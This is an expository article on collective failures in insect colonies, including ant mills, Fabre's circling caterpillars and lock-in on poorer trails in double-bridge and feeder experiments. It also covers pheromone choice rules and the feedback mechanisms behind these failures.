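# Collective failures in insect societies: ant mills, trail lock-in, split swarms and colony collapse

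## How insect colonies coordinate, and what counts as a collective failure

Argentine ants that have marked a long path to food mostly keep using it after a shorter path opens. Each ant follows the trail as it normally would, so the colony keeps taking the longer path.

That experiment, which Goss and colleagues reported in 1989, is a standard example of a collective failure, a poor result that the members of a group produce together while each behaves normally. Ants and honeybees, and looser groups such as tent caterpillars, coordinate without a leader. The mechanisms that usually bring them to good food and good nest sites can also keep them at bad ones. Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié (2012), in *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, trace both kinds of result to the same few factors.

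### Coordination without a leader

Jeanson and colleagues point out that animals, and especially invertebrates, rarely make group decisions by sharing what they know, comparing the options and agreeing. The groups are too large and too spread out, and each member has only part of the information. An ant queen doesn't give orders either. Earlier writers attributed a colony's coordination to its "spirit" or "soul". In the early 1980s Jean-Louis Deneubourg, of the Free University of Brussels, and the biologist Jacques Pasteels showed with simulations and mathematical models that simple rules could produce it.

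Local rules are behaviours that depend only on what one individual senses nearby. For example, the more young German cockroaches there are under a shelter, the less likely any of them is to leave it. This rule alone is enough to explain why a group with two identical shelters ends up mostly under one of them within 24 hours. *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* (Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard, 2018) models a different rule, used by desert harvester ants. A forager waiting in the nest goes out at a rate that depends on how often it has recently touched antennae with foragers bringing food in. The waiting ant cannot measure how much seed lies outside, but frequent contacts are a fair sign that others are finding it.

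Recruitment is any signal by which one insect brings others to a place or a task. Many ants recruit with a trail pheromone, a chemical they lay on the ground that other ants follow. A scout that finds good food marks the ground on its way home. Nestmates smell the trail, or respond to the scout's movements, and set out. In some species they can follow the chemical by themselves, while in others the scout has to guide them. Ants that reach the food mark the path too. The chemical evaporates, so a trail lasts only while ants keep renewing it.

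Honeybees recruit with the waggle dance, which a returning forager performs on the vertical comb inside the dark hive. She runs forward while shaking her body, circles back and repeats the run, tracing a figure of eight. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, describe how the dance encodes location. The angle of the run from vertical matches the angle between the food and the direction of the sun, so a run straight up the comb means the food is towards the sun, and a run 90° to the left means it is 90° to the left of the sun. Longer runs mean the food is farther away. Bees also dance for longer when the food is more profitable, according to *Machine learning reveals the waggle drift’s role in the honey bee dance*. Scouts use the same dance to advertise cavities when a swarm needs a new home.

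The signal depends on the bees around the dancer. When Lin and colleagues removed bees from the part of the comb where foragers dance, returning foragers danced less often and indicated direction and distance less precisely. Dancers with few followers seem to wander looking for more, which makes their runs more variable.

Unlike a bee's dance, which ends when the bee stops dancing, an ant's trail remains after the ant has left, so it can keep drawing ants to a place that is no longer the best one. Jeanson and colleagues suggest that species that recruit by direct contact may be less likely to get stuck on a poor choice.

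### Feedback and its effects

Recruitment creates positive feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Ants on a trail leave pheromone, which attracts more ants, which leave more pheromone. Similarly, when honeybees defend a hive, a sting left in a target releases an alarm pheromone that draws other bees to attack the same target.

In negative feedback, a change causes a response that reduces it. Crowding is a common source. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues found that crowding at feeders led black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) to spread evenly between the feeders, despite strong recruitment (*Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, 2012). Negative feedback can also be a signal. Honeybees that meet attackers at a food source produce a stop signal, and other bees then stop dancing for that source.

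Most colonies combine positive and negative feedback, and the combination does not always reach a steady state. *Mixed-feedback oscillations in the foraging dynamics of arboreal turtle ants* (Valentine, Gordon and Bizyaeva, 2025) presents a model in which pheromone laying provides the positive feedback and evaporation provides the negative feedback. In the model, the two together can make traffic in and out of the nest rise and fall indefinitely.

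Symmetry breaking occurs when positive feedback amplifies a chance difference between equal options, so that a group settles mostly on one of them. When two identical branches of a bridge connect nest and food, black garden ants put most of their traffic on one branch, and which one varies from trial to trial. They lose nothing by this, since the branches are the same length.

It becomes harmful when the better option arrives late. Lock-in occurs when a group stays with an option after a better one has become available, as the Argentine ants do on their long path. Models predict that such ants will stay on the path for longer than the pheromone would last by itself, because their traffic renews it.

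A system is bistable when it has two stable states under the same conditions and its history determines which one it settles into. *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective* (Manoj and Prasath, 2026) gives an example from a model of ants on a two-branched bridge. When one branch is 1% longer than the other, a simulated colony that starts on the longer branch stays there, while a colony with no initial bias picks the shorter one. When the difference is 5%, only one stable state remains, and the colony takes the shorter branch. In this model, a colony therefore gets stuck on the longer branch only when the two branches are nearly equal in length.

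A closely related effect is hysteresis, in which the conditions that tip a system into a state differ from those that tip it back. Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks (2001), in *Phase transition between ordered and disordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants*, found it in colonies that forage either along organised trails or in a disorganised way without trails. *Self-organized patterns and traffic flow in colonies of organisms* explains that when food is hard to find, colonies have difficulty starting a trail but can sustain an existing one.

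### A test for collective failure

Insect groups come to grief in all sorts of ways, and most of them have little to do with coordination. A result counts as a collective failure when three conditions hold:

1. The individuals follow their normal rules.
2. The group's outcome is worse than an alternative available to it.
3. The interaction between individuals keeps the outcome that way.

Forest tent caterpillars meet all three about as clearly as any case. Jeanson and colleagues describe experiments that offered caterpillars a choice between a nutritionally balanced food and an unbalanced one. Single caterpillars strongly preferred the balanced food. Groups chose at random and then stayed at whichever food they had found first. The caterpillars were laying and following silk, as they always do, and the better food was within reach, but the silk built up so quickly that it kept the group at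 its first find. The comparison with single caterpillars makes the case convincing because it shows that the animals can tell the foods apart and act on the difference.

Bad luck does not meet the second condition. A swarm that moved into the best hollow tree in the area had no better option when it chose, even if a storm brought the tree down a week later.

Disease usually fails the other two parts of the test. Sick bees may not behave normally, and a virus that kills half the workers in a hive does that damage whether or not the bees respond to one another. But an infection may start a decline that the colony's own response then carries further, and the later part of that decline could still meet the test.

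Individual error is easier to distinguish from collective failure. An ant that loses the trail has made a mistake, but that alone does not keep the colony in error. Deneubourg and colleagues have argued that some error helps a colony, since lost ants sometimes come across better food or a shorter path. An individual error can start a collective failure, which consists of other insects copying the error and so keeping it going.

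The third condition is the hardest to check. Jeanson and colleagues show why with a simulation of 26 cockroaches and two shelters, which they ran a thousand times for each set of conditions. When every simulated cockroach strongly preferred the same shelter, most ended up there even if they did not respond to one another. An observer who saw only the final crowd could not have told a collective decision from 26 separate ones. The difference was clear when the shelters were identical, because cockroaches that ignored one another split evenly between them, while those that responded strongly to one another gathered in one. Similarly, an apparent collective failure, such as a crowd at a poor food source, may only reflect each individual's own preference for that source.

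Researchers can therefore test the animals alone, as in the caterpillar experiments, or weaken the interaction and see whether the bad outcome still occurs, which is easiest in a model. When only returning ants marked the ground in Manoj and Prasath's model, outbound ants could not reinforce their own choice of branch, and there was no second stable state in which the colony could get stuck on the longer one. The colony could get stuck only when outbound ants also marked heavily, and Argentine ants mark in both directions.

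### A bad outcome and a bad rule

Whether a collective behavior counts as "worse" can depend on the baseline chosen for comparison. Circling looks like a malfunction in ants, but a beach-dwelling worm, *S. roscoffensis*, also moves in circular mills. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* proposes that the circling pulls in worms from the edges until they form dense films that catch sunlight. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to judge a pattern by its shape.

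Even a clearly bad outcome does not show that the rule behind it is bad. Suppose a colony that relies on strong trails gathers 100 units of food on an ordinary day, but one day in fifty it gets stuck on a poor trail and gathers 50. It averages 99 units a day. A second colony follows a more cautious rule, never gets stuck, and gathers 95 units every day. Someone who watched only the bad days would recommend the second rule, even though it brings in less food overall.

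Something like this seems to hold for real groups. Jeanson and colleagues conclude that choosing collectively is on average more accurate than choosing independently, with some notable exceptions. The silk that holds the caterpillars to the wrong food also keeps the group together. If staying together benefits a caterpillar more than a balanced meal does, the rule may be a good one even though it leads to a poor diet in this choice. The feeding experiments do not show whether staying together has that much benefit.

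In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) extend the argument by asking how strong positive feedback should be. They treat it as a heuristic, a quick rule that needs little information. In their model, groups with weak feedback barely decide. With three options, one of them slightly better than the rest, 36% of individuals settle on the best and 32% on each of the others. Strong feedback can gather nearly everyone at one option, but chance or a head start may then determine which. Groups do best at an intermediate strength, close to the point where more than one stable state first appears. If that is right, a colony that decides well is always close to conditions in which it could lock in, and some lock-in may be unavoidable. The best strength also rises with the number of options, so feedback that works well with four food sources can work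 badly with two.

Nicolis and colleagues also decline to call a group irrational just because its starting point affects its choice. A group can do better by staying put if it would lose more by moving than it would gain. For the ants on the long path, the fair comparison is between the extra walking and whatever they would lose by establishing a new trail.

The model of Manoj and Prasath shows that a trap can arise without a badly designed rule. They derived each ant's movement as the most efficient way to collect rewards at the food and at the nest, with a bonus for outbound ants that stay near returning ones. Laying and following a trail came out of that calculation, but ants that act optimally by this standard can still end up on the longer branch. The bonus is an assumption, and the result does not prove that real trail rules are optimal.

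Averages are a poor guide when a failure is fatal, because a dead colony cannot recover the way it could after a day wasted on a bad trail. Selection could still favour a rule that occasionally kills a colony if the rule helps enough other colonies. Testing this claim is much harder than testing one about daily food intake, and it requires knowing how often the failure happens in nature.

### Four failures and one question

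Researchers have studied four kinds of collective failure enough to compare them. The most famous is the circular mill, or ant mill, a closed loop of insects following one another or their trail. Delsuc (2003), in *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History*, describes how mills form when a group of army ants is cut off from the main column of a raid. Mills can be fatal, and one column in British Guiana circled for more than a day. Lock-in on a poor trail is less dramatic but much easier to reproduce in a laboratory.

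The other two failures involve honeybees. A swarm looking for a home normally relies on a quorum, the number of scouts at a site that triggers the swarm's preparations to move there. Sometimes a swarm takes off while its scouts still disagree, or it reaches a deadlock, in which support stays balanced between competing sites and the swarm makes no decision. In an established colony, when foragers die too fast, workers start to forage younger than usual (precocious foraging), and the colony may dwindle until it collapses.

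The four failures might share one structure, in which positive feedback holds a group in a poor state while a better one is available. This fits the ants on the long path well. It fits a deadlocked swarm less well, because no option wins enough support to lock the swarm in. A dwindling honeybee colony is not choosing between options, so any likeness to the ants would have to lie in the way its losses lead to further losses.

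## Insects seen walking in circles, 1896 to 1944

Just before noon on 30 January 1896, a line of caterpillars in the greenhouse of the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre climbed a large palm vase and began to walk around its rim. Most were still there a week later. Fabre (1916) described that week almost day by day in *The Life of the Caterpillar*. The next reports of insects trapped in a circle concern army ants and come from the Americans William Morton Wheeler, William Beebe and T. C. Schneirla.

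### Fabre's caterpillars on the rim of a vase

Pine processionary caterpillars live in shared silk nests and go out at night to eat pine needles. They walk in single file, each touching the one in front with its head and adding a thread of silk to the path. They follow the silk home in the dark. The silk also brings together caterpillars that have scattered to feed, which matters because only a large group can build a nest thick enough for winter.

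The caterpillar at the front of a procession is there by chance. On new ground it has no silk to follow, so it swings its head from side to side and picks a route, while the rest follow the silk. When Fabre removed the front caterpillar, the second one began to search in the same way.

Fabre wanted to know what the caterpillars would do on a path with no end. He first tried to make one by lifting the silk behind a procession and laying it down in front, but the silk broke or the front caterpillar turned away from it. He found a suitable loop in the rim of the vase. After about a quarter of an hour, the front of the line returned to its starting point and closed the circle. Fabre then swept away the caterpillars that were still climbing and brushed off every thread between the rim and the ground. The caterpillars had formed the loop themselves, but they stayed in it partly because he had removed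 the side paths.

The rim was 1.35 metres around. The longest procession Fabre had seen was twelve or thirteen yards long and contained about 300 caterpillars. At that spacing, the rim would hold roughly 35.

In the closed ring every caterpillar had another in front of it, so none searched for a route. They walked all afternoon and into the evening, slowing down as the air cooled. Caterpillars from the other nests came out to feed on pine branches that Fabre had provided. Those on the rim did not go down to eat, although a branch was close by, and the next morning they started circling again.

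Hard frosts on the following nights broke the ring. After the first frost, the caterpillars lay in two heaps. When they warmed up, they formed two lines, each with a leader free to leave the track. Neither did, and the lines soon joined into a ring again. After the second frost, one caterpillar set off from outside the track and led six others down into the vase. They climbed the palm, found nothing they could eat, followed their own thread back and rejoined the ring.

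These excursions left a silk thread behind, and half the group later followed it into the vase and came back. On 4 February, a warm day, one caterpillar went over the outer edge of the rim and four followed it. They got halfway down the side and climbed back up, although Fabre had put pine needles at the foot of the vase, less than nine inches from them. Two days later the whole group began to come down by the path those five had started, some alone and some in short lines. By sunset the last of them was back in the nest.

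Fabre estimated that the caterpillars had completed 335 laps. He assumed that they had rested for half of the seven days, which left 84 hours of walking at about 9 centimetres a minute. At that pace a lap takes 15 minutes, which matches the time the first lap took. The total is much less certain because it depends on his guess about rest.

The track was evidence against another explanation Fabre considered, that the caterpillars stayed up there because the way down was too difficult. At one point it dipped under the ledge and came up again about eight inches farther on, so every caterpillar walked upside down without trouble for part of each lap. Fabre had marked both ends of this detour in pencil on the first day, and the caterpillars kept to it all week.

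Fabre's observations suggest that the caterpillars kept circling partly because a closed ring has no front, a more specific explanation than his own conclusion that they lacked even a glimmer of reason. Any caterpillar could search for a route when it was at the front, but it normally could not change the group's direction from anywhere else. The silk track also mattered, because when a gap opened in the ring, the caterpillar behind it usually stayed on the track even though it had nobody to follow.

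The case meets two of the conditions for a collective failure, since the caterpillars were following their normal rules and food was within reach. It is less clear how much they trapped one another, because Fabre reports no trial with a single caterpillar on the rim. A lone caterpillar might also have kept circling by following its own thread.

### Wheeler's captive army ants

Army ants also depend on one another's trails, in far larger groups. According to AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 16*, between 150,000 and 700,000 workers link their bodies to form a temporary nest around the queen and the young. When enough light reaches them, the outer ants let go and spill onto the ground, and a raiding column grows along the easiest path at up to 20 metres an hour. The workers are almost blind and find their way largely by following chemical trails.

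The entomologist Wheeler saw captive ants of the species *Eciton schmitti* form a circular column. Schneirla (1944), in *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, discussed this laboratory case alongside the circular trails of processionary caterpillars. Wheeler's observation was almost certainly part of his early work on the army ants of Texas, which included *The Female Of Eciton Sumichrasti Norton* (Wheeler, 1900), with notes on the ants' habits, and *The Males of Some Texan Ecitons* (Wheeler and Long, 1901).

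A mill in captivity is weaker evidence about wild colonies than one in a forest, because the wall of a container can lead a column back onto its own trail, as the rim of the vase did for Fabre's caterpillars, and the ants have nowhere else to go. A captive mill does show that army ants will follow a closed trail when they meet one.

### Beebe's column in British Guiana

The most famous mill formed in the open, around the naturalist Beebe's field station in British Guiana, now Guyana. He described it in a 1921 book. The ants were *Eciton burchelli*, a species whose largest raids involve up to 200,000 foragers.

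Before this colony began to circle, Beebe's party had broken up its nest next to the station's outhouse and killed about three quarters of the ants with chemicals. Late in the afternoon the survivors still raided a small wasps' nest and carried off the larvae. That night Beebe's party found them wandering with no common direction.

At six the next morning Beebe saw a broad column of ants hurrying towards the river and followed it in both directions. It ran from the outhouse down to the beach, through dense undergrowth and a hollow log, then up the bank and back through light forest. Its two ends met on a fallen log a few feet from where the nest had been, a finding he checked repeatedly before he believed it.

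The column was six ants wide in many places. Most of the ants carried eggs or larvae, although many carried food, and Beebe took this as a sign that the colony was moving to a new home. Several kinds of beetle and fly that live among army ants circled with them. One fat beetle had to stop every few feet to rest while the ants ran over it.

At noon heavy rain fell for an hour and the column almost disappeared. When the sun came out, the ants re-formed the column and went on circling. They were still moving at midnight. By the second morning many had dropped their loads and the pace had slowed. The column then shrank to a single thin line.

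The circling ended when one exhausted ant left the loop and walked off along the beach, confusing the line behind it. Several ants followed its scent instead of the trail back to the outhouse, and the rest of the survivors followed them down the beach and into the jungle. Beebe never learned what happened to them.

Beebe's account contains an error that later writers have repeated. He measured the loop at 1,200 feet, timed ants with loads at 2 to 2¾ inches a second, and calculated that one lap took about two and a half hours. But a lap would take two hours at the slower speed and a little under an hour and a half at the faster one. A lap of two and a half hours would mean a speed of 1.6 inches a second, well below anything he recorded. Laps did get slower as the ants tired, but he based his figure on the speeds he had measured.

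The correction also fits the rest of Beebe's account better. He guessed that an ant might have gone round fifteen times. That would take more than 37 hours at two and a half hours a lap, but between 22 and 30 hours at the corrected figure, which is closer to the time from his first sight of the column to its decline on the second morning.

The table compares Beebe's mill with Fabre's. The lap times come from dividing the length of each loop by the walking speed.

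| | Fabre's caterpillars | Beebe's army ants |
|---|---|---|
| Length of loop | 1.35 m | 1,200 feet (366 m) |
| Walking speed | 9 cm a minute | 2 to 2¾ inches (5 to 7 cm) a second |
| Time for one lap | 15 minutes | About 1½ to 2 hours |
| Number of laps | 335 (Fabre's estimate) | Perhaps 15 (Beebe's guess) |
| Duration | Seven days | At least a day |
| Ending | All returned to the nest | Survivors left; fate unknown |

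Both circles re-formed after they were broken. The caterpillars went back to their silk after the frosts, and the ants went back to their loop after the rain. Each mill ended only when a few individuals strayed and marked a new trail. Others then followed it, just as they had followed the old trail around the circle.

Beebe's mill is a poor guide to how healthy colonies behave. The ants had survived a chemical attack, which may have weakened them or made it harder for them to follow a trail, and some of the exhaustion he saw may have been poisoning. He does not mention whether the queen survived. If the ants were no longer behaving normally, the case fails the first condition for a collective failure, even if it meets the other two.

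Beebe gave no detailed account of how the loop formed. He imagined a "Spirit of the Army" that normally drove the ants on but was helpless here. Deneubourg and Pasteels later replaced this kind of explanation with simple rules. The position of the join suggests a more ordinary cause, though this is only a guess. Ants that had wandered around the old nest site all night would have left trails there, and a column that set out from the site and curved back towards it could easily have run into one of them.

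### Schneirla's mill on Barro Colorado Island

Schneirla, an animal psychologist, had studied army ants on Barro Colorado Island in the Panama Canal Zone since the early 1930s. His 1944 paper for the American Museum of Natural History analysed a mill that another species, *Eciton praedator*, formed there in the open. He dealt separately with how the mill had probably begun and why the column had persisted, which have different explanations.

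This paper is the source of the usual account of how a mill begins, in which a group of ants is cut off from a raid's main column. In a passage reprinted in the New Statesman, a biologist names a disturbance of the ants' chemical communication as the cause. The separated ants can no longer follow the colony's trail, but they can still follow one another. If the ants in front curve round and meet the ants behind them, or the trail those ants have just laid, the column closes into a loop.

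Beebe's ants don't fit this account well. They were carrying the colony's young, which raiding foragers would not normally do, and they had no main column to lose, because Beebe's party had destroyed the nest. In both accounts, a group had lost its connection to the colony's normal trails. The size of the group and the cause of the separation seem to matter less.

Once the column has closed into a loop, it can continue without the disturbance that started it, through the same positive feedback that maintains a good foraging trail. The loop's trail may be faint at first, but every lap strengthens it and makes the ants less likely to leave. Unlike ants on a foraging trail, ants in a closed loop don't reach food or the nest, either of which could change what they do next.

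Schneirla also compared the ants with some schooling fish that swim in a rotating ring, a behaviour Parr had analysed earlier. Fish leave no trail in the water, so the ring lasts only while each fish keeps responding to the others around it. If they scatter, nothing remains to bring them back to the same circle. Army ants respond both to their neighbours and to the marks on the ground.

Beebe's account of a rainstorm suggests that chemical marks can be important in keeping ants on a loop. The column almost vanished for an hour in the rain, but the ants then resumed the same 1,200-foot route. Some ants may have stayed on the loop throughout and guided the others, so this doesn't prove that the trail survived without them. Nobody at the time had measured how fast the chemical decays, and researchers only later simulated ants that form mills by responding directly to one another.

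The paper ends by comparing how different ants orient themselves and how this relates to milling. An ant that can also navigate by landmarks or the sun has information that does not come from its nestmates, and it could notice that it was passing the same place again. A nearly blind army ant relies mostly on the trail and the ants around it.

Schneirla called his case "unique". He had been working on army ants for more than ten years, much of that time in a forest where they are common, so his description is some evidence, though not a measurement, that mills in the open are rare. A small mill deep in the forest could easily form and break up unseen, and both famous cases come from places where scientists lived and worked.

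### Two popular claims about ant mills

Wheeler almost certainly described an ant mill before Beebe, in captive *Eciton schmitti*, although popular accounts often credit Beebe with the first description. Wheeler was already publishing on the habits of Texan army ants 21 years before Beebe's book. Beebe may still have been the first to describe a mill in the wild. Fabre watched caterpillars circling before either of them observed an ant mill.

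A more serious mistake is the claim that the ants always circle until they all die. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) says that there is no way to break the cycle and that the ants march until they die of exhaustion. Its example is Beebe's column, but Beebe saw that column break up and the surviving ants walk away.

The New Statesman passage makes the same claim and attributes it to a 1971 work by Schneirla. Some mills may well end like that, particularly small ones in which no ant strays or the strays find nothing worth following. Beebe's mill probably killed many of its ants too. The column shrank from six ants wide to a single line, but he did not count how many had died and how many had only dropped out.

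Exhaustion could also break the circle, which the popular version leaves out. Fabre thought that only fatigue and cold could free his caterpillars, because when a tired one stops, a gap opens and the caterpillar behind the gap can turn off. In Beebe's column, the ants that stayed in line kept the circle going until a half-dead ant left the trail and drew the others after it.

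## Ant colonies that stay on the worse trail, 1989 to 1992

Fabre's caterpillars and Beebe's army ants escaped their circles because a few individuals strayed and others followed. Ants also stray from ordinary foraging trails, and some find a shorter path or better food, but the rest of the colony often fails to follow. In the late 1980s researchers in Brussels began to study this failure with small bridges and feeders of sugar water. Schneirla had to be in the forest when a mill formed, but the Brussels group could produce this failure on demand by choosing when the better option appeared.

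### The double bridge

Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, connected a colony to food with a bridge that split into a short and a long branch that later rejoined. Each ant chose a branch at one fork on the way out and at another on the way home. When both branches were open from the start, most ants ended up using the short one. When the short branch opened only after the ants had established a trail on the long one, most ants kept to the long one.

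The colony can find the short branch without any ant comparing the two. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, measured this species' walking speed at just under 2 centimetres a second. If the branches were 20 and 40 centimetres long, an ant would need about 10 seconds to cross the short one and 20 to cross the long one. At first neither branch is marked, and the ants divide evenly. Those on the short branch reach the far fork 10 seconds earlier, so they start marking that end sooner. Ants heading home then find a little more pheromone on the short branch, take it slightly more often and mark it again. Those returning by the short branch also reach the nest end sooner, so ants setting out find the same small difference there. Positive feedback then amplifies the difference.

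In this account, being shorter gives the short branch only a head start. Once equal numbers of ants use both branches, each centimetre of the long one receives as much pheromone per minute as each centimetre of the short one. A lead of 10 seconds can decide the outcome while both branches have almost no pheromone, but it makes no difference if ants have already been marking the long branch for an hour.

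The older trail also fades slowly. Perna and colleagues cite tests in which the activity of extracts from the ants' abdomens had a half-life of about four hours. At that rate, a trail that no ant renewed would keep 84% of its strength after an hour. A synthetic version of the main compound had a half-life of only about 30 minutes, so the half-life of a real trail is uncertain.

Argentine ants don't seem to stop marking a path that already has plenty of pheromone, either. In a master's thesis that Perna and colleagues also cite, Gerbier watched ants cross a narrow bridge on their way to food. The share of ants marking was 31% after 10 minutes and 26% after 20, which was not a significant change. If ants marked less on a strong trail, a new trail would have some chance to catch up.

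In 1990 Deneubourg and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge with two equal branches. Both branches carried similar numbers of ants at first, but most of the traffic later settled on one of them, an example of symmetry breaking. The researchers also used data from the experiment for a formula that describes what an ant does at a fork.

### The choice rule

The formula gives the probability that an ant takes branch A:

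P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, counted in marks, one for each ant that has walked there. The constant k is the attraction of a branch with no pheromone. The larger k is, the more pheromone the ants have to lay before their choices depart much from an even split. The exponent n determines how strongly they favour the branch with more pheromone. When n is 1, the probability that an ant chooses a branch is proportional to k plus the number of marks on that branch. When n is above 1, ants can favour the stronger branch by more than its share of the pheromone.

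Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *The Trail Less Traveled*, give k = 20 and n = 2 for Argentine ants, based on earlier experiments. Suppose branch A has 30 marks and branch B has 10. Adding k gives 50 and 30, which square to 2,500 and 900. The probability of taking A is then 2,500 divided by 3,400, or about 74%. Branch A holds 75% of the pheromone, so at this stage the ants respond slightly less than proportionally. With ten times as many marks on both branches, the probability rises to 88%.

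| State of the bridge | Marks on A | Marks on B | Ants that take A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ant has crossed | 1 | 0 | 52% |
| Light traffic | 30 | 10 | 74% |
| Heavy traffic | 300 | 100 | 88% |
| B has only just opened | 200 | 0 | 99% |

The same rule therefore accounts for both of Goss and colleagues' results. On a bare bridge, a single mark barely shifts the next choice, and the colony can still settle on whichever branch gains a lead. If the long branch has 200 marks when the short one opens, only about one ant in 120 tries the short one. That ant's mark raises the next ant's chance of choosing the short branch from 0.82% to 0.90%. But before another ant is likely to try it, about 120 more have marked the long branch, and the chance has dropped to 0.4%.

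This decline depends on the exponent. If n were 1, about 8% of the ants would try the new branch. Ignoring evaporation, that share would on average stay at 8% as marks built up on both branches, so the colony would be slow to change. With n = 2, the new branch's share falls even while a few ants are using it.

An exponent of 2 does not guarantee a one-sided result, though. Lanan and colleagues simulated colonies with four identical food patches and scored each run from 0, for equal use of all four, to 1, for use of only one. With n = 2, the typical score was 0.604 when k was 0. When k was 20, it was 0.026, lower than with a strictly proportional rule. The simulated ants had to lay enough pheromone to outweigh k, and colonies with more foragers came closer to doing so. Earlier researchers had studied the effect of forager numbers by calculating the model's steady states.

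The values are also less general than they look. For black garden ants (*Lasius niger*), earlier work gave k = 6 and n = 2, so that a single mark would attract 58% of the ants. But Lanan and colleagues warn that such estimates may partly reflect the surface the ants walked on. Jeanson and colleagues describe a test that gave black garden ants a choice between two branches covered with different kinds of paper. The ants preferred one paper, apparently because it made the pheromone easier to detect, and the colony's choice changed although the ants' behaviour had not.

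### A richer feeder that came late

A trail can also be worse because it leads to poorer food. In *Le recrutement de masse*, a 1987 conference paper, Beckers, Deneubourg and Pasteels tested whether colonies would leave a weak sugar solution for a much stronger one. A journal article followed in 1990.

The researchers kept a colony of black garden ants in a plaster nest, with an aluminium bridge to a foraging area 80 centimetres square. They first offered a 0.1 molar sugar solution, about 34 grams per litre. Once the number of ants at the feeder had levelled off, they added a second feeder with a 1 molar solution, which held ten times as much sugar in the same volume.

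Some ants found the new feeder, drank, and marked a trail back to the nest, but the trail was too weak to attract many others. Most recruits followed the older trail as soon as they left the nest and ended up at the poor feeder, so the colony did not switch.

The ants could tell the solutions apart. When the researchers put out both feeders at the same time, the colony mostly used the richer one. With two equally rich feeders, it used both for a while and then abruptly favoured one. The order in which the feeders appeared made the difference, as it did on the double bridge.

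Beckers and colleagues then compared species that recruit in different ways. The pavement ant *Tetramorium caespitum* begins with group recruitment, in which an ant that has found food leads a few nestmates to it. As the trail grows stronger, more ants follow it without a leader. Foragers that had drunk at the late feeder went home, and about 10 minutes later the first groups were on their way to it. Trail-following then replaced group recruitment, and the colony moved to the richer food.

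| Species | How it recruits | After the richer feeder appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *Lasius niger* | Trail alone | Stayed at the poor feeder |
| Argentine ant | Trail alone | Stayed at the poor feeder |
| *Tetramorium caespitum* | Led groups and trail | Switched to the rich feeder |
| *Myrmica sabuleti* | Led groups and trail | Switched to the rich feeder |
| *Leptothorax unifasciatus* | One ant leads one other | Used both equally |

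Beckers and colleagues attribute the difference to the leader's memory. An ant that remembers where it drank can lead a group there even when a stronger trail leads elsewhere. In a species that relies on the trail alone, an ant that discovers food can recruit others only with the pheromone it can lay by itself. *T. caespitum* and *L. niger* suit this comparison because they often live in the same places and both have colonies of around 5,000 workers.

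The *L. unifasciatus* colony ended up using both feeders about equally. This ant recruits by tandem running, in which a single follower keeps in physical contact with its leader. The researchers had expected the colony to switch to the rich feeder because leaders pass on its location very precisely, and pairs did reach it quickly. They suggest that the foragers are loyal to whichever feeder they already use, so leading nestmates to a better one is not enough to move the colony.

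Five species is a small sample, and the paper does not give the number of trials for any of them. Still, both species that switched combine leaders with a trail, while both that stayed rely on the trail alone. The researchers had also predicted how *M. sabuleti* and the Argentine ant would behave before testing them.

Czaczkes, Salmane and colleagues (2016), in *Private information alone can trigger trapping of ant colonies in local feeding optima*, argue that ants' own memories can be enough to keep a colony at a poor food source it found first. If every forager returns to the place where it last ate, the colony will stay there even if no ant influences another. If that is why the ants stayed on the worse trail, this would not meet the third condition for a collective failure, that interaction between the ants keeps the bad outcome in place.

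Memory explains the behavior of new recruits less convincingly, because an ant that has never visited either feeder has no habit to follow. Beckers and colleagues thought the ants caught by the old trail were recruits leaving the nest. Both causes may have operated together, with the trail first bringing ants to the poor feeder and memory bringing them back. To separate the two, a researcher would have to remove the pheromone from the path and leave the experienced ants in place, or remove the experienced ants and leave the pheromone.

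Beckers and colleagues also doubted that the black garden ants' behaviour was as bad as it looked. Species that collect sweet secretions from aphids depend on a few large food sources that stay in place for a long time, so a colony may gain by committing many ants to each source and maintaining a strong trail. In the experiment, a few ants kept visiting the rich feeder throughout, so the colony would already have had foragers who knew about it if the first source had run dry. A laboratory feeder that stays full shows the disadvantage of a persistent trail but gives the colony little chance to benefit from it.

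### Turning back on a long path

Black garden ants are much better at choosing between paths. In *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path by the ant Lasius niger*, Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) gave colonies two paths of varying length and shape between the nest and a foraging area. The colonies consistently chose the shorter path, and a large majority of the ants used it.

The researchers compared models of three possible mechanisms with the experimental data. The first was the head start that the shorter path gets when ants lay pheromone in both directions. The second was that each ant varies how much pheromone it lays depending on the shape of the path. The third was U-turns, which contributed much more than the head start. The proportion of ants that turned back depended on the length and shape of the path and on the strength of the trail.

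U-turns can help ants favour the short path. Suppose 100 ants reach the fork and 50 take each path. If 20 of those on the long path turn round and take the short one, 70 ants have crossed by the short path and 30 by the long one. Later ants then find a clear difference in pheromone between the paths, even though no ant had a preference at the start.

An ant that has walked some distance in what seems the wrong direction can make a U-turn before finishing the journey, using information it did not have at the fork. An ant at a poor feeder has no equivalent clue, because it cannot tell from weak sugar water whether there is a better feeder nearby. This may be why the same species chooses well between paths but gets stuck on the worse of two feeders.

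It also suggests how a colony could leave an established long path, since every ant that turns back gets another chance at the fork. But if ants are less willing to turn back on a well-marked path, this correction will be weakest once the long path is heavily marked, which is when the colony most needs it.

Argentine ants also respond to the shape of a path. Theraulaz and his coworkers found that, without other cues, the ants divided evenly at a fork with two equal angles. At an uneven fork, two thirds took the branch that deviated less from their current direction. Garnier, Guérécheau and colleagues (2009), in *Path selection and foraging efficiency in Argentine ant transport networks*, found that the ants were also more likely to make a U-turn after a sharper turn at a fork.

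Researchers can mistake these effects for the effect of length in a bridge experiment. If the short branch also runs straighter, two thirds of the ants may take it before the bridge has any pheromone, and the trail then amplifies a preference unrelated to travel time. For a fair test, the branches have to leave the fork at the same angle. Outside the laboratory, preferring the straighter route may help the ants, since it will often be the shorter one.

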